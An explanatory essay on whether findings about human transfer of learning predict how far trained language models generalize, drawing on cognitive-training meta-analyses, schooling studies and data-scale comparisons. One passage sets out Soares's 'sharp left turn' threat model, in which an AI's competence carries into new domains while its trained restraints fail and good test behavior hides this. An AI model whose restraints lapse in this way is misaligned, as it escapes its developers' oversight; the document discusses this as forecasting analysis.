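# Human transfer of learning and neural network training: where the comparison fails

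## The inference from human learning to trained networks

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one task has on the learning or performance of another. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly because schools depend on it. For example, a pupil learns arithmetic from an exercise book and needs it in a shop. More recently, AI researchers have used the psychologists' findings to make two contradictory predictions about how well neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, will perform on tasks outside their training.

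People who practise one skill rarely improve at distant ones. The narrow prediction is that, if networks learn as people do, a network trained on programming contests will be good at them and at little else. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why a model (the usual word for a trained network) that excels at contest problems does not also become a programmer with good judgment. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, answered with two hypothetical students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem and memorizes every technique. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem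 they can find, generate variations and train on them all.

The prediction that AI systems will generalize widely is based on human evolution. Human brains evolved long before anyone did calculus or built a rocket, yet people managed both. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects AI systems to follow a similar course. He points out that people landed on the moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering, and he thinks an AI system could likewise master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats.

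Both observations about people can be true at once. The psychologist Detterman (1993) conceded that civilization looks like a history of transfer, with new inventions arising from old principles, but argued that people seldom transfer anything. As an example, he described the university as full of professors who are each trying to make one significant transfer. Part of the tension goes away because one person can carry a principle into a new field, and everyone else can then learn it there by ordinary instruction. A civilization can therefore spread into new domains while most of its members transfer very little. The two predictions also rest on different human counterparts for the training of a network. The counterpart is a person's hours of practice in the narrow prediction and the natural selection that produced the person's brain in the wide one.

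### Near and far transfer

Perkins and Salomon (1992) observe in *Transfer of Learning* that any learning involves a little transfer, since a pupil always shows what she has learned at some later time and often in another room. The term becomes useful when there is a contrast to draw, as when a teacher wants to know whether a pupil who writes grammatically in an English test also speaks grammatically at home. Transfer can also do harm. Carrying the word order of a first language into a second is an example of negative transfer.

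Near transfer is transfer to a task that closely resembles the trained one. For example, someone who can drive a car can drive a small rented truck more or less automatically because the steering wheel and gear shift are familiar. Far transfer is transfer to a task that has little obvious in common with the trained one, as when a chess player applies the principle of controlling the center to politics. Sala and Gobet, in *Working Memory Training in Typically Developing Children*, count the step from analytic geometry to calculus as near transfer and the step from Latin to mathematics as far transfer.

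Perkins and Salomon warn that near and far "resist precise codification", and one of their own examples shows why. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves rings of different sizes among three pegs according to fixed rules. Researchers have rewritten the puzzle as a story about three monsters who pass crystal globes of different sizes to one another under logically equivalent rules. The two versions have almost nothing in common on the surface, and Perkins and Salomon leave open whether taking a strategy from one to the other is near or far transfer. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of research, replaces the single scale with nine dimensions relevant to transfer and concludes that any single estimate of the size of far transfer is misguided.

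The difficulty grows when the learner is a network, because "far" in the human literature means far for a person. Latin and mathematics are far apart for a schoolchild, but they may not be for a network trained on enormous amounts of both.

### A general mechanism and a broad set of skills

Domain generality is the degree to which one ability or mechanism serves many unrelated kinds of task. Psychologists disagree about how much of it the human mind has. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides hold a view known as massive modularity, on which the mind resembles, in words that appear in *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". On the other side, *Darwin in Mind* contains a plain example of a domain-general mechanism: associative learning, the process by which animals learn which events go together.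 A standard account of it, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, fits in one line:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

Here V is how strongly the animal currently expects an outcome, λ is how strong that expectation would be if the outcome fully justified it, and α and β set the speed of learning. When the outcome is surprising, the gap between λ and V is large and the expectation changes a lot. As the gap closes, learning stops. Researchers have used this one rule to explain foraging in honeybees, avoidance in goldfish and some kinds of inference in people.

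A honeybee has a domain-general learning mechanism, but its skills are not broad. Conversely, a person may have a very wide range of skills because she learned each one separately. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* gives the examples of children in industrialized countries learning to tie their shoes, take the bus and play soccer, which are skills with no clear biological basis. That children can acquire all of them is evidence about the learning mechanism, but it doesn't show that tying shoes helps with soccer. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* notes that definitions of general intelligence often confuse the two senses, with some referring to results on tasks and others to processes.

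Lessons in chess or a programming language train highly specific skills. Working memory training, which Sala and Gobet study, aims to enlarge the small store in which people hold and manipulate information while they think. Its advocates hope that a larger store will help with everything that draws on it. A learner may use a general mechanism such as working memory for a lifetime without enlarging it.

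Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is specialized and only feels general because people cannot perceive their own blind spots. They write that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays much better is not particularly hard to create. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to this line of argument, saying that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time, memory and attention people can handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems. The dispute is largely about what "general" means. Hassabis and Musk describe what the brain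 could learn without limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe what people can do within them, which is what matters for a forecast.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, often many billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish.

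Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The developer feeds the network a very large body of text, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A loss function measures how badly it did:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(actual next token | the text before it)

where N is the number of tokens. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of one in a hundred it adds about 4.6. The training program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Repeated over the whole body of text, this procedure yields a model that can continue almost any passage plausibly. The update rule is domain-general, and in fact it is a close relative of Rescorla–Wagner, since both correct an expectation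 in proportion to its error. As the honeybee shows, that settles little about how broad the resulting skills will be.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward. In the simple form that Sutskever describes to Patel, the model works on a problem for perhaps thousands of steps and produces a solution, a grader scores it, and the score becomes the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until there is a solution to grade. A value function, which estimates partway through how well things are going, would give an earlier signal, much as a chess player who loses a piece can tell she blundered before the game ends.

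Sutskever stresses that nobody has to decide what to pretrain on, because pretraining uses all the data, but somebody has to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning. That choice raises the question of how much training on the chosen tasks transfers to all the others.

Once training ends, the developer releases the model with frozen weights, so nothing in one conversation changes the weights used in the next. The model still adapts to the text in its current input, and researchers call this in-context learning.

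The psychologists' definition of transfer applies easily to trained networks. A researcher can measure a model's performance on task B, fine-tune it on task A, and measure it on B again. The change in performance is the transfer from A to B, and it can be negative.

### Three premises

An argument from people to networks needs three premises, though its advocates often state only one of them:

- The finding premise: people show pattern X.
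- The cause premise: feature F of human learning causes X.
- The sharing premise: network training also has F.

These premises imply that networks will show X, provided that the cause premise means F is enough to produce X even in a learner unlike a person in every other respect. If F produces X only in combination with something else, such as fatigue or a short childhood, a network with F alone may behave quite differently.

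Suppose that adults who memorize a city's bus timetable get no better at learning its train timetable. Someone proposes that this is because they learned the bus timetable by rote, adds that networks also learn by rote, and predicts that training a network on bus timetables will not help it learn train timetables.

The premise about human learning might be false. Perhaps the experimenter tested everyone late in the evening, and the same people do learn the trains faster the next morning. Then there is no human pattern to extend to trained networks.

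The inference can also fail when the finding about people is correct but its explanation is wrong. People might fail at the train problems because timetables bore them by then, not because they learned by rote. In that case, even if the network does learn by rote, as claimed, the human result gives no reason to expect it to fail, since a network does not get bored.

The sharing premise fails if rote learning is what prevents transfer in people but the network learns in some other way. For example, a network trained on ten thousand bus timetables might encode regularities in its weights, such as more frequent service at rush hour and a last departure around midnight, that also help with train timetables.

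A network that picks up such regularities does improve at train timetables, so the prediction is wrong. If the finding or the cause is what fails, the prediction loses its support but may still come true for some other reason. A forecaster who relied on that support no longer has any particular basis for predicting how networks will do on timetables.

The narrow prediction needs experimental evidence that far transfer in people is small and rare. It also needs a cause, and Perkins and Salomon's article offers several candidates. People apply practised routines automatically only when the surroundings resemble those in which they practised. Transfer to remote tasks usually takes a deliberate, effortful search for connections, which many learners never make. Experts also rely on large stocks of specialized knowledge that may be of little use elsewhere. It is far from obvious that a network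 shares all of these causes. The reliance on specialized knowledge seems the most likely to apply to networks.

Sutskever's analogy of two students, one with 10,000 hours of contest practice and one with 100, shows how much a comparison between people and models can leave out. Patel asked him what in a model corresponds to whatever the student with 100 hours had before she started practising. Sutskever answered that she has "it", a factor he had seen in a fellow undergraduate and did not explain further. He also said that he doesn't think pretraining has a human analogue, although he sees some similarities to childhood and to evolution. But every model that practises contest problems has already been pretrained. If pretraining has no human counterpart, the student with 10,000 hours is an uncertain guide to how practice will affect a model, and the analogy works better as an illustration of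 narrowness than as evidence for it.

In the wide prediction, the cause premise is Soares's claim that accurate and useful thinking has a simple logical structure, somewhat like arithmetic. He holds that many different training tasks therefore teach the same lessons, and that a system that has learned them can apply them nearly anywhere. The sharing premise is that training a network on enough tasks will teach it those lessons too. Goldfeder and colleagues would contest the finding, since they deny that human abilities are general. The essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* disputes the cause, attributing the human leap to the accumulation of culture across generations.

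### What forecasters have at stake

If the narrow prediction is right, new abilities arrive roughly one at a time, in the order developers build training tasks for them. Forecasters should then watch what developers choose to train on, and discount high test scores when the training closely resembled the test. Sutskever suspects that this resemblance is common, because teams that design reinforcement learning tasks take inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the tests they hope to do well on. He thinks this, combined with weak generalization, could explain why 2025 models scored so well on hard tests and yet, when a user reported a bug, might introduce a second one and then bring back the first. Automation would also be expensive, since each new kind of work would need its own training.

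If the wide prediction is right, systems will develop abilities that nobody trained for, and tests on familiar tasks will give little warning. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which systems begin to work well in domains far beyond their training. He expects their competence to carry over to the new domains but the restraints their developers trained into them to fail there, and he thinks the result could threaten the entire world. Good behavior in earlier tests would not reassure him, because he would expect to see it whether or not the restraints would later fail.

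Some positions fall in between. Sutskever imagines a future system as something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows rather little and learns each job after release, as a new employee does. On that view, forecasters should estimate how quickly the system learns unfamiliar work. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise want researchers to judge AI by how fast it adapts to new tasks. That speed would depend heavily on how much learning one job helps with the next.

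## What experiments on human transfer found

The narrow prediction about networks is based on the finding that people who practise one task rarely get better at a distant one. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth gave the classic account in 1901. Their volunteers practised judging the areas of rectangles, and improved less at judging other sizes and shapes than at the ones they had practised. Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two have elements in common. If so, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

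Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, attribute much of a chess master's strength to knowledge of tens of thousands of meaningful configurations of pieces. These configurations rarely occur outside chess, so knowing them does little to help a student of mathematics.

The theory doesn't define what counts as an element. Two tasks can share concepts as well as sights and sounds, so after almost any case of transfer someone can point to something the tasks had in common. The theory is easier to test when researchers say in advance what the tasks share. Sala and Gobet describe an experiment of roughly this kind with four action video games that differed in pace and in how much selective attention they required. Players improved only in the abilities exercised by the game they played.

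Three of the nine dimensions of distance in Barnett and Ceci's 2002 review concern what a person transfers: the kind of skill, the kind of improvement (in speed or accuracy, for example), and whether the person has to recall the right skill unprompted or only carry it out. The other six concern the circumstances: subject matter, place, time elapsed, purpose, whether the person is alone or with others, and medium. Transfer can be far on one dimension and near on the others. If a child practises memorizing sequences on a computer and takes a reasoning test the following week, any transfer is far in subject matter but near in time and place. Most training experiments look for this kind of transfer.

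### Lessons in chess, music and memory

On average, chess players outscore non-players on tests of cognitive ability by half a standard deviation, according to a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that Sala and Gobet report. That gap could arise because chess sharpens the mind or because people with sharp minds take up chess. To separate the two explanations, researchers teach chess to one group, compare it with a control group, and test both groups before and after. They often report the result as an effect size known as Hedges' g:

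g = [(T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)] / SD × (1 − 3/(4N − 9))

T₁ and T₂ are the trained group's average scores before and after training, C₁ and C₂ are the control group's, SD is the standard deviation of scores before training, and N is the number of participants. The last factor slightly adjusts the result for small samples. On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, a g of 0.2 means the trained group gained about 3 points more than the controls.

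Sala and Gobet pooled experiments on children and young adolescents and found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations for chess lessons, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training. The benefits were smaller in studies with active control groups, which did some other engaging activity, so their members also enjoyed the novelty and may have expected to improve. Passive control groups carried on as usual. For music, the effect was 0.25 against passive controls and 0.03 against active ones. For working-memory training, it was 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10.

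Unlike far transfer, near transfer was about as large against active controls as against passive ones. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, with an effect size of 0.46 against passive controls and 0.44 against active ones. Since active controls don't eliminate every effect, it is more credible that expectation and novelty produced most of the apparent far transfer.

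### Pooling the meta-analyses

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of other meta-analyses. It draws on 332 samples with 21,968 participants and 1,555 effect sizes, and fits three models. Model 1 covers near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks. Model 2 covers far transfer from the same training to abilities such as reasoning, processing speed and language. Model 3 adds six more meta-analyses to Model 2, on video games, music, chess and exergames (games that combine mental and physical exercise).

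| Model | Samples | All studies | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Working memory, near transfer | 99 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2. Working memory, far transfer | 119 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3. All programs, far transfer | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The sample counts are for all studies. With active controls only, they drop to 62, 70 and 134.

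Publication bias arises because journals prefer positive results. A small study tends to be published only if it finds a large effect, so the least precise published studies report the biggest gains. The main correction that Sala and colleagues used fits a line relating effect size to imprecision, then estimates the effect that a perfectly precise study would have found. When this method gave no sign of a real effect, they generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero. That rule favors their conclusion, but it can't have mattered much, since the far-transfer effects with active controls were already 0.03 and 0.04 before any correction.

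The studies were also small, with a median group of about 20 people. A study needs about 175 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. With groups of 20, the effects researchers detect will mostly be implausibly large, and many will be flukes. This helps explain why early studies of cognitive training reported large gains that later researchers failed to reproduce.

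Sala and colleagues also tested whether some programs work better than others. Before any correction, the average far-transfer effects of the ten meta-analyses in Model 3 ranged from 0.04 to 0.19, a spread that sampling error alone could explain. They concluded that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition", but they granted that, strictly speaking, their findings apply only to the programs and populations they examined. The evidence on some programs is limited. Only three chess samples and four samples of older adults playing video games had active controls.

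Sala and colleagues pooled all the active-control studies of far transfer directly and got an effect of 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). The top of that range is about one IQ point. Some researchers have suggested that the average hides a minority who benefit a lot. Gobet and Sala reply in *Cognitive training* that if the average is zero and some people gain, training must harm others, which they consider absurd. Their argument works only if the average is exactly zero. If one participant in ten gained 0.3 and nobody else gained anything, the average would be 0.03, the same as the pooled result. There is no good evidence that such a minority exists, but the averages don't rule it out.

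Sala and colleagues doubt that even the near transfer came from a larger working memory. Working-memory training helped typically developing children more than adults (0.49 against 0.14, with active controls and the correction for publication bias), and they think this is because children pick up new skills faster. Working memory is closely related to reasoning and school performance, so a larger one should have improved those too. More likely, the trainees learned strategies that work on similar tasks, as the common-elements theory predicts.

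### The dispute over music

The most detailed challenge to these results concerns music. In 2020 Sala and Gobet published a larger meta-analysis of music training, with 54 studies and 254 effect sizes. The average effect was 0.184, but only 0.056 in studies with active controls, and they concluded that music training does nothing for children's general cognitive or academic skills. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalyzed the same data with the same computer program and reached a different conclusion.

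Bigand and Tillmann objected mainly to the choice of control groups. In some studies, the music group learned music while the control group practised phonological skills, such as picking out the sounds in words. Both groups then took a phonological test, which measured far transfer for the musicians and near transfer for the controls. An effect near zero here means only that music lessons helped about as much as direct practice did. They removed the 21 most unbalanced comparisons, 18 of which involved phonological training. They also removed effect sizes calculated without a test before training, and seven more that had an outsized influence on the result. The average effect was then 0.234. Two other recent meta-analyses had found 0.26 and 0.28.

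They also analyzed the 21 lopsided comparisons separately. The music group was 0.126 behind the controls, but the confidence interval ran from −0.350 to 0.099, so the data fit anything from a clear disadvantage to a slight advantage. Bigand and Tillmann suggest that far transfer from music may rival near transfer from language training, but eight studies with so wide an interval give that little support.

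Bigand and Tillmann also disputed the claim that the benefit vanishes when researchers assign children to groups at random. Sala and Gobet had found a significant difference between randomized and non-randomized studies only after removing five influential effect sizes. When Bigand and Tillmann reran the procedure, they found nine such effect sizes, and the difference was no longer significant once they removed all nine.

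The 0.234 average combines studies with active and passive controls. Bigand and Tillmann report that the type of control made no significant difference (p = 0.163), but this is weak evidence that there is no difference, and placebo effects could still account for part of the 0.234. Their objection to the lopsided control groups is still sound in principle, and it also applies to the second-order meta-analysis, which included music studies with the same flaw. It doesn't affect the working-memory results.

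Gobet and Sala defend the null result but don't address the reanalysis of the music data. They respond instead to a 2020 meta-analysis in which Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. Gobet and Sala object that the meta-analysis counted some studies more than once, left out studies after 2016, and mixed near with far transfer. They say a proper control activity should be demanding, should make people expect to improve, and should lack only the ingredient that the researchers are testing. By that standard, Bigand and Tillmann have a point, because phonological practice trains the skill that a phonological test measures.

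Training in one skill may therefore not improve distant skills at all. On the most favorable reading of the evidence, music lessons improve them by perhaps a quarter of a standard deviation, which would still be a small effect and well short of the near transfer that working-memory training gives children.

### What a year of school does

Schooling lasts much longer than any of these programs and covers far more ground. Researchers can't keep children out of school at random, so they rely on situations that resemble an experiment. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 142 effect sizes from 42 data sets with over 600,000 participants. Some of the studies compare people who had similar intelligence scores early on but then spent different lengths of time in education. Others use changes in the law. Norway, for example, raised compulsory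 schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. Economists compared the later test scores of over 100,000 men from areas that had made the change and areas that had not yet done so, and estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year. The remaining studies use the cutoff date for starting school, since children born just before and just after it are almost the same age but a full year apart in schooling.

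Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated that each additional year of education adds roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. The gains lasted across the lifespan and appeared in every broad category of ability they studied. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* breaks the estimates down into gains of 5.23 points from starting school a year earlier, 2.06 from an extra year of basic education, and 1.20 from an extra year of higher education, or about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.08 standard deviations.

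The estimate for higher education is the least secure. It compares people who had similar intelligence test scores before some of them went to university, but the tests are not perfectly reliable. If those who went were somewhat more able than their early scores showed, they would pull ahead later even if university taught them nothing. *A formal model* finds a smaller effect after allowing for this. The gains at younger ages are more secure, and a different method supports them. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* uses genetic differences associated with longer schooling as a natural experiment and estimates a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points, per year of schooling.

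Part of the gain from schooling is near transfer or simply learning, not far transfer, because schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic and intelligence tests include questions on both. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different cognitive tests at about age 70. They compared three statistical models. In the first, education raised whatever the ten tests measure in common, in the second it raised scores on certain tests directly, and in the third it did both. The model with only direct effects fitted best. Education was related to scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly to memory for a story, and had no detectable direct link to the other three, which tested holding and manipulating items in mind.

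These results suggest that schooling improves many particular skills but has little effect on general ability. But the comparison was close in one check, where the researchers adjusted every test for childhood scores, and a study of people aged 70 may miss gains that faded earlier. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022), however, used school-entry cutoffs to study 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems as well as acquired knowledge. Children don't spend most of the school day practising abstract puzzles, so at least some of this improvement looks like transfer.

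*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* offers several reasons why schooling might improve memory and reasoning. Knowledge gives people better strategies for both. School also demands more working memory and reasoning than most alternatives do, which may help these abilities grow as a child develops. Breadth probably helps too. Someone who has studied a dozen subjects has learned far more elements that a new task might share than someone who has practised one memory game, so the common-elements theory can accommodate the results of both schooling and memory training.

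The simplest difference between schooling and training experiments is time. Suppose a school year contains 900 hours of lessons and raises IQ by 2 points, and that gains build up evenly. Then 25 hours would raise it by about a twentieth of a point, which is less than 0.004 standard deviations. An experiment would need around a million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. Training experiments therefore cannot distinguish no far transfer from far transfer at the rate schools achieve. They are, however, strong evidence against the more ambitious hope behind working-memory training, that a few weeks of the right exercise can achieve what otherwise takes years.

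Studies of schooling and studies of training also use different comparisons. Schooling studies usually compare a year of school with a year without it, which is closer to using a passive control group than an active one. Placebo effects are unlikely to explain gains that persist for decades, but some of the contrast between schooling and training arises because training studies are held to a stricter test.

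### Fine-tuning as the nearest counterpart

The participants in the training experiments could already talk, and most had spent years at school. The experimenters gave them some hours of practice at one activity and tested whether their other abilities changed. The closest equivalent for a neural network is fine-tuning after pretraining. If the human results apply to networks, a modest amount of fine-tuning on chess problems should improve a model's chess, perhaps help with similar puzzles, and leave its other abilities roughly unchanged.

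The human results give no such guidance about pretraining. No experiment in this literature limited a person's upbringing to one subject, such as chess, or compared people with broad and narrow upbringings. Studies of schooling come closer because they cover years of varied instruction, and they show modest gains across many abilities. But children have already been learning for years when they start school, whereas pretraining starts from random weights.

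Human training experiments are most comparable to brief fine-tuning, because a few weeks of memory exercises add very little to what a ten-year-old has already learned. Developers can also fine-tune a model very heavily, which is more like Sutskever's imagined student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Nobody in the training experiments practised that much, so a forecaster who wants to know how intensive reinforcement learning on contest problems affects a model has to look to research on experts.

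Unlike in a human study, an experimenter who fine-tunes a model can copy it, train one copy and leave the other alone. The copies start out identical and neither expects to improve, so the selection and placebo effects that cause so much trouble in human studies disappear. A problem similar to the placebo effect remains, because fine-tuning on chess may teach a model to lay out its answers in the form a test requires, or to work longer on a problem before answering. Either could raise its scores on unrelated tests without any transfer of chess knowledge. The equivalent of an active control group would be another copy fine-tuned on different material in the same format.

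A more serious mismatch is that fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it did well before, because it changes weights the model also uses for other tasks. When Sala and colleagues corrected for publication bias, they assumed that the true effect of training on other abilities could not be negative. This is reasonable for people, since nobody expects chess lessons to damage a child's reading. The human experiments provide no estimate of how often fine-tuning causes such damage or how severe it is.

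Sala and Gobet believe people failed to transfer because practice mostly supplies knowledge specific to the activity. If they are right, fine-tuning will show the same pattern only if what it adds to a model is equally specific. A model that learned from chess problems to check each step before moving on might use that habit elsewhere. Researchers can measure whether models pick up such habits, for example by training a language model on puzzles and testing it on other work, and the result should count for more in a forecast than any of the human averages.

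## Breadth of training data: one life against the written record

Nothing in a person's life is quite like pretraining, and the most obvious difference is the sheer amount of text.

### Counting words and tokens

A person who hears and reads 20,000 words a day from birth to the age of 20 would take in about 1.5 × 10⁸ words. This is a moderate assumption. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts a rough upper bound on the speech around a child at a million words a month, or about 33,000 a day. Adding two or three books a week, he gets as many as 4 × 10⁸ words for a 20-year-old. Someone who grew up with little speech and no books would have met about 3 × 10⁷.

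Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, but some publish it. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, gives a figure of 12.5 trillion tokens. The developers counted them with their own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The other tokenizers they compared cut text more finely, and with any of them the same text comes to more than 15 trillion tokens, or 1.5 × 10¹³. That is about 100,000 tokens for each of the person's 1.5 × 10⁸ words. At 20,000 words a day, a person would need roughly two million years to get through it.

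The ratio is closer to 40,000 for the well-read 20-year-old and about 500,000 for the one who heard little speech. Other models were trained on more text. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4, a pair of models that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens, over sixty times the 500 billion that Frank gives for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

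These ratios are a little too high, because a word often takes more than one token. If a token averages three quarters of a word, 100,000 becomes about 75,000. Repetition inflates the ratios more. Lampinen, in *Rich data drive generalization*, mentions a 61-word sentence that appears more than 60,000 times in a standard training corpus. The copies total about 3.5 million tokens, almost a year of a child's listening, but contain only 61 words of new material. Even if nine tenths of a corpus were repetition, the ratio would be around 10,000, and people also hear the same sentences repeatedly.

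For transfer, the variety of the text matters more than the amount. Motif's developers mixed general, technical, multilingual and reasoning-oriented text, expanding from 19 datasets to 57 during training. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point out that modern training text often covers almost the whole internet, including informal messages and posts as well as books and news. Even a very well-read person knows the literature of only a few professions.

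### Distance depends on the learner

Because psychologists judge near and far with an ordinary person in mind, a forecaster who wants to know whether a model can do some task needs to compare the task with everything the model has already met. Write d(t, e) for how little a task t has in common with an earlier experience e, and E for all of a learner's experience. The distance from the learner to the task is then the distance from the closest thing in E:

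D(t, E) = min d(t, e), over all e in E

If one learner's experience includes all of another's and more, the first learner's minimum distance d to a task will be the same or smaller. The formula is crude because nobody has a single scale for d (Barnett and Ceci needed nine dimensions) and a learner can encounter something without learning it.

Latin and mathematics are far apart for a schoolchild, but Newton wrote the *Principia* in Latin, and other mathematicians of his time and earlier also wrote in Latin. If a network is trained on these works and their translations and commentaries, the two subjects appear together many times in its training data.

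This undermines the sharing premise of the narrow prediction. Each piece of a network's knowledge may be as specialized as the expert knowledge that seems to limit transfer in people. But a network has pieces from nearly every subject that people write about, while a person has them from only a few specialties.

In a commentary on an article by Futrell and Mahowald, Resnik imagined aliens who learn to produce language by reading all the text ever produced. He asked why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their heads to match ours. Futrell and Mahowald replied that linguists would still learn a lot from studying the aliens. We can also imagine a woman whose brain works like other people's, except that she has spent two million years reading every library and has forgotten nothing. Resnik's doubt doesn't apply to her, since her mechanisms are human by assumption.

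Suppose a woman has read much of the written record, and an examiner who takes her for an ordinary adult gives her a puzzle about monsters passing crystal globes. She recognizes it at once as a version of the Tower of Hanoi because she has read the psychologists' papers on it. She does equally well on contract law and organic chemistry. The examiner concludes that she is astonishingly good at far transfer, but she may not have transferred anything, because she had already read about each task or a very similar one.

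Next, the examiner gives her 25 hours of chess lessons and tests her mathematics before and after. The human experiments give no reason to expect an improvement. So she has ordinary, weak transfer, yet she can answer questions on almost anything. Networks that learned exactly as people do could also combine weak transfer with wide ability. The human experiments show that practice at one task adds little to another, but a forecaster can't tell from this how many tasks a model will manage.

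The imagined reader would still fail at some things, such as riding a bicycle, even after reading every cycling manual. If somebody invented a new board game, she would have to work out how to play it from what she knows of other games, so her performance would depend on transfer. For a model, the corresponding tasks are work that people rarely write about and anything that appeared after its developers collected the training text (March 2026 for Motif 3).

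A model that has read about a task may still be unable to do it. Sutskever gives the example of a model that fixes one bug by bringing back another, though it had surely read a great deal about debugging. So D indicates, at best, which tasks a model might be able to do.

### Links that people have already made

The libraries also contain connections between subjects. A finance textbook may explain that a change of variables turns the standard equation for pricing stock options into the equation physicists use for heat flow. Somebody had to notice this, but students since then have learned it like any other fact.

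Perkins and Salomon blamed weak transfer partly on the effort of searching for remote connections. A network can often skip the search because its training text already contains the connections. The sharing premise fails here too, so the narrow prediction again underestimates what models can do.

The breadth of the training data also makes the wide prediction harder to confirm. A model that answers well in many distant fields may seem to have learned the general lessons about thinking that Soares expects, but it might be repeating connections that people wrote down. The answers rarely show which is true, because a remembered connection and a newly found one look the same in writing. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, grants that models combine pieces of knowledge and generalize from known examples, and notes that critics often accuse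 them of relying mainly on memory.

An experimenter could test whether a model infers a connection or repeats one it has read by deleting every statement of the connection from the training text, training a new model on the rest, and checking whether it still makes the connection. For a model the size of Motif 3, this would mean searching trillions of tokens and repeating all of pretraining. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a small scale, with rules of English grammar, in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*.

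One of the rules concerns words like "herself". In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word has to refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong. A sentence clearly reveals this rule when it mentions more than one person the word might refer to. Such sentences made up about 0.07% of the text that Yang and colleagues collected to resemble what children hear and read. They removed these sentences, along with equally revealing examples of a rule for forming questions, and trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on the remaining text. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they followed the rule. A model passed an item if it assigned the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

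After training on 50 million words, the models scored 65% without the revealing sentences and 62% with them. After 30 million, they scored about 57% or 58% either way. The models could therefore learn what they did about the rule from related sentences, though Yang and colleagues caution that some sentences they left in may have contained important clues. Two related English constructions are also much more alike than heat and stock options. The experiment shows that models can find some connections themselves, but it can't show how many of the more distant ones they are repeating from their training data.

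### What is common in the text

The same study gives a clear example of a model's performance depending on its training text. English speakers can shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you wanna meet?" but not in "Who do you wanna sing?" when asking who should sing. Yang and colleagues trained models of the same design on either their child-like collection, which was mostly transcribed speech at the smaller sizes, or the same number of words from Wikipedia. Only about one in nine thousand sentences (0.011%) in their largest Wikipedia collection contains "wanna".

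With 10 million words, the models trained on child-like text got 65% of the pairs right and the models trained on Wikipedia got 26%. With 100 million words, the scores were 92% and 66%. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with the same architecture, was trained on far more text than any of these, 40 gigabytes of it and mostly written, but scored 44%, lower than the models trained on 10 million words of child-like text. Yang and colleagues suspect that models with too few examples rely on which question words usually go with which verbs, which would explain scores below chance. The Wikipedia results varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 16 and 23 points at 10 and 100 million words, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between the Wikipedia and child-like text models is large.

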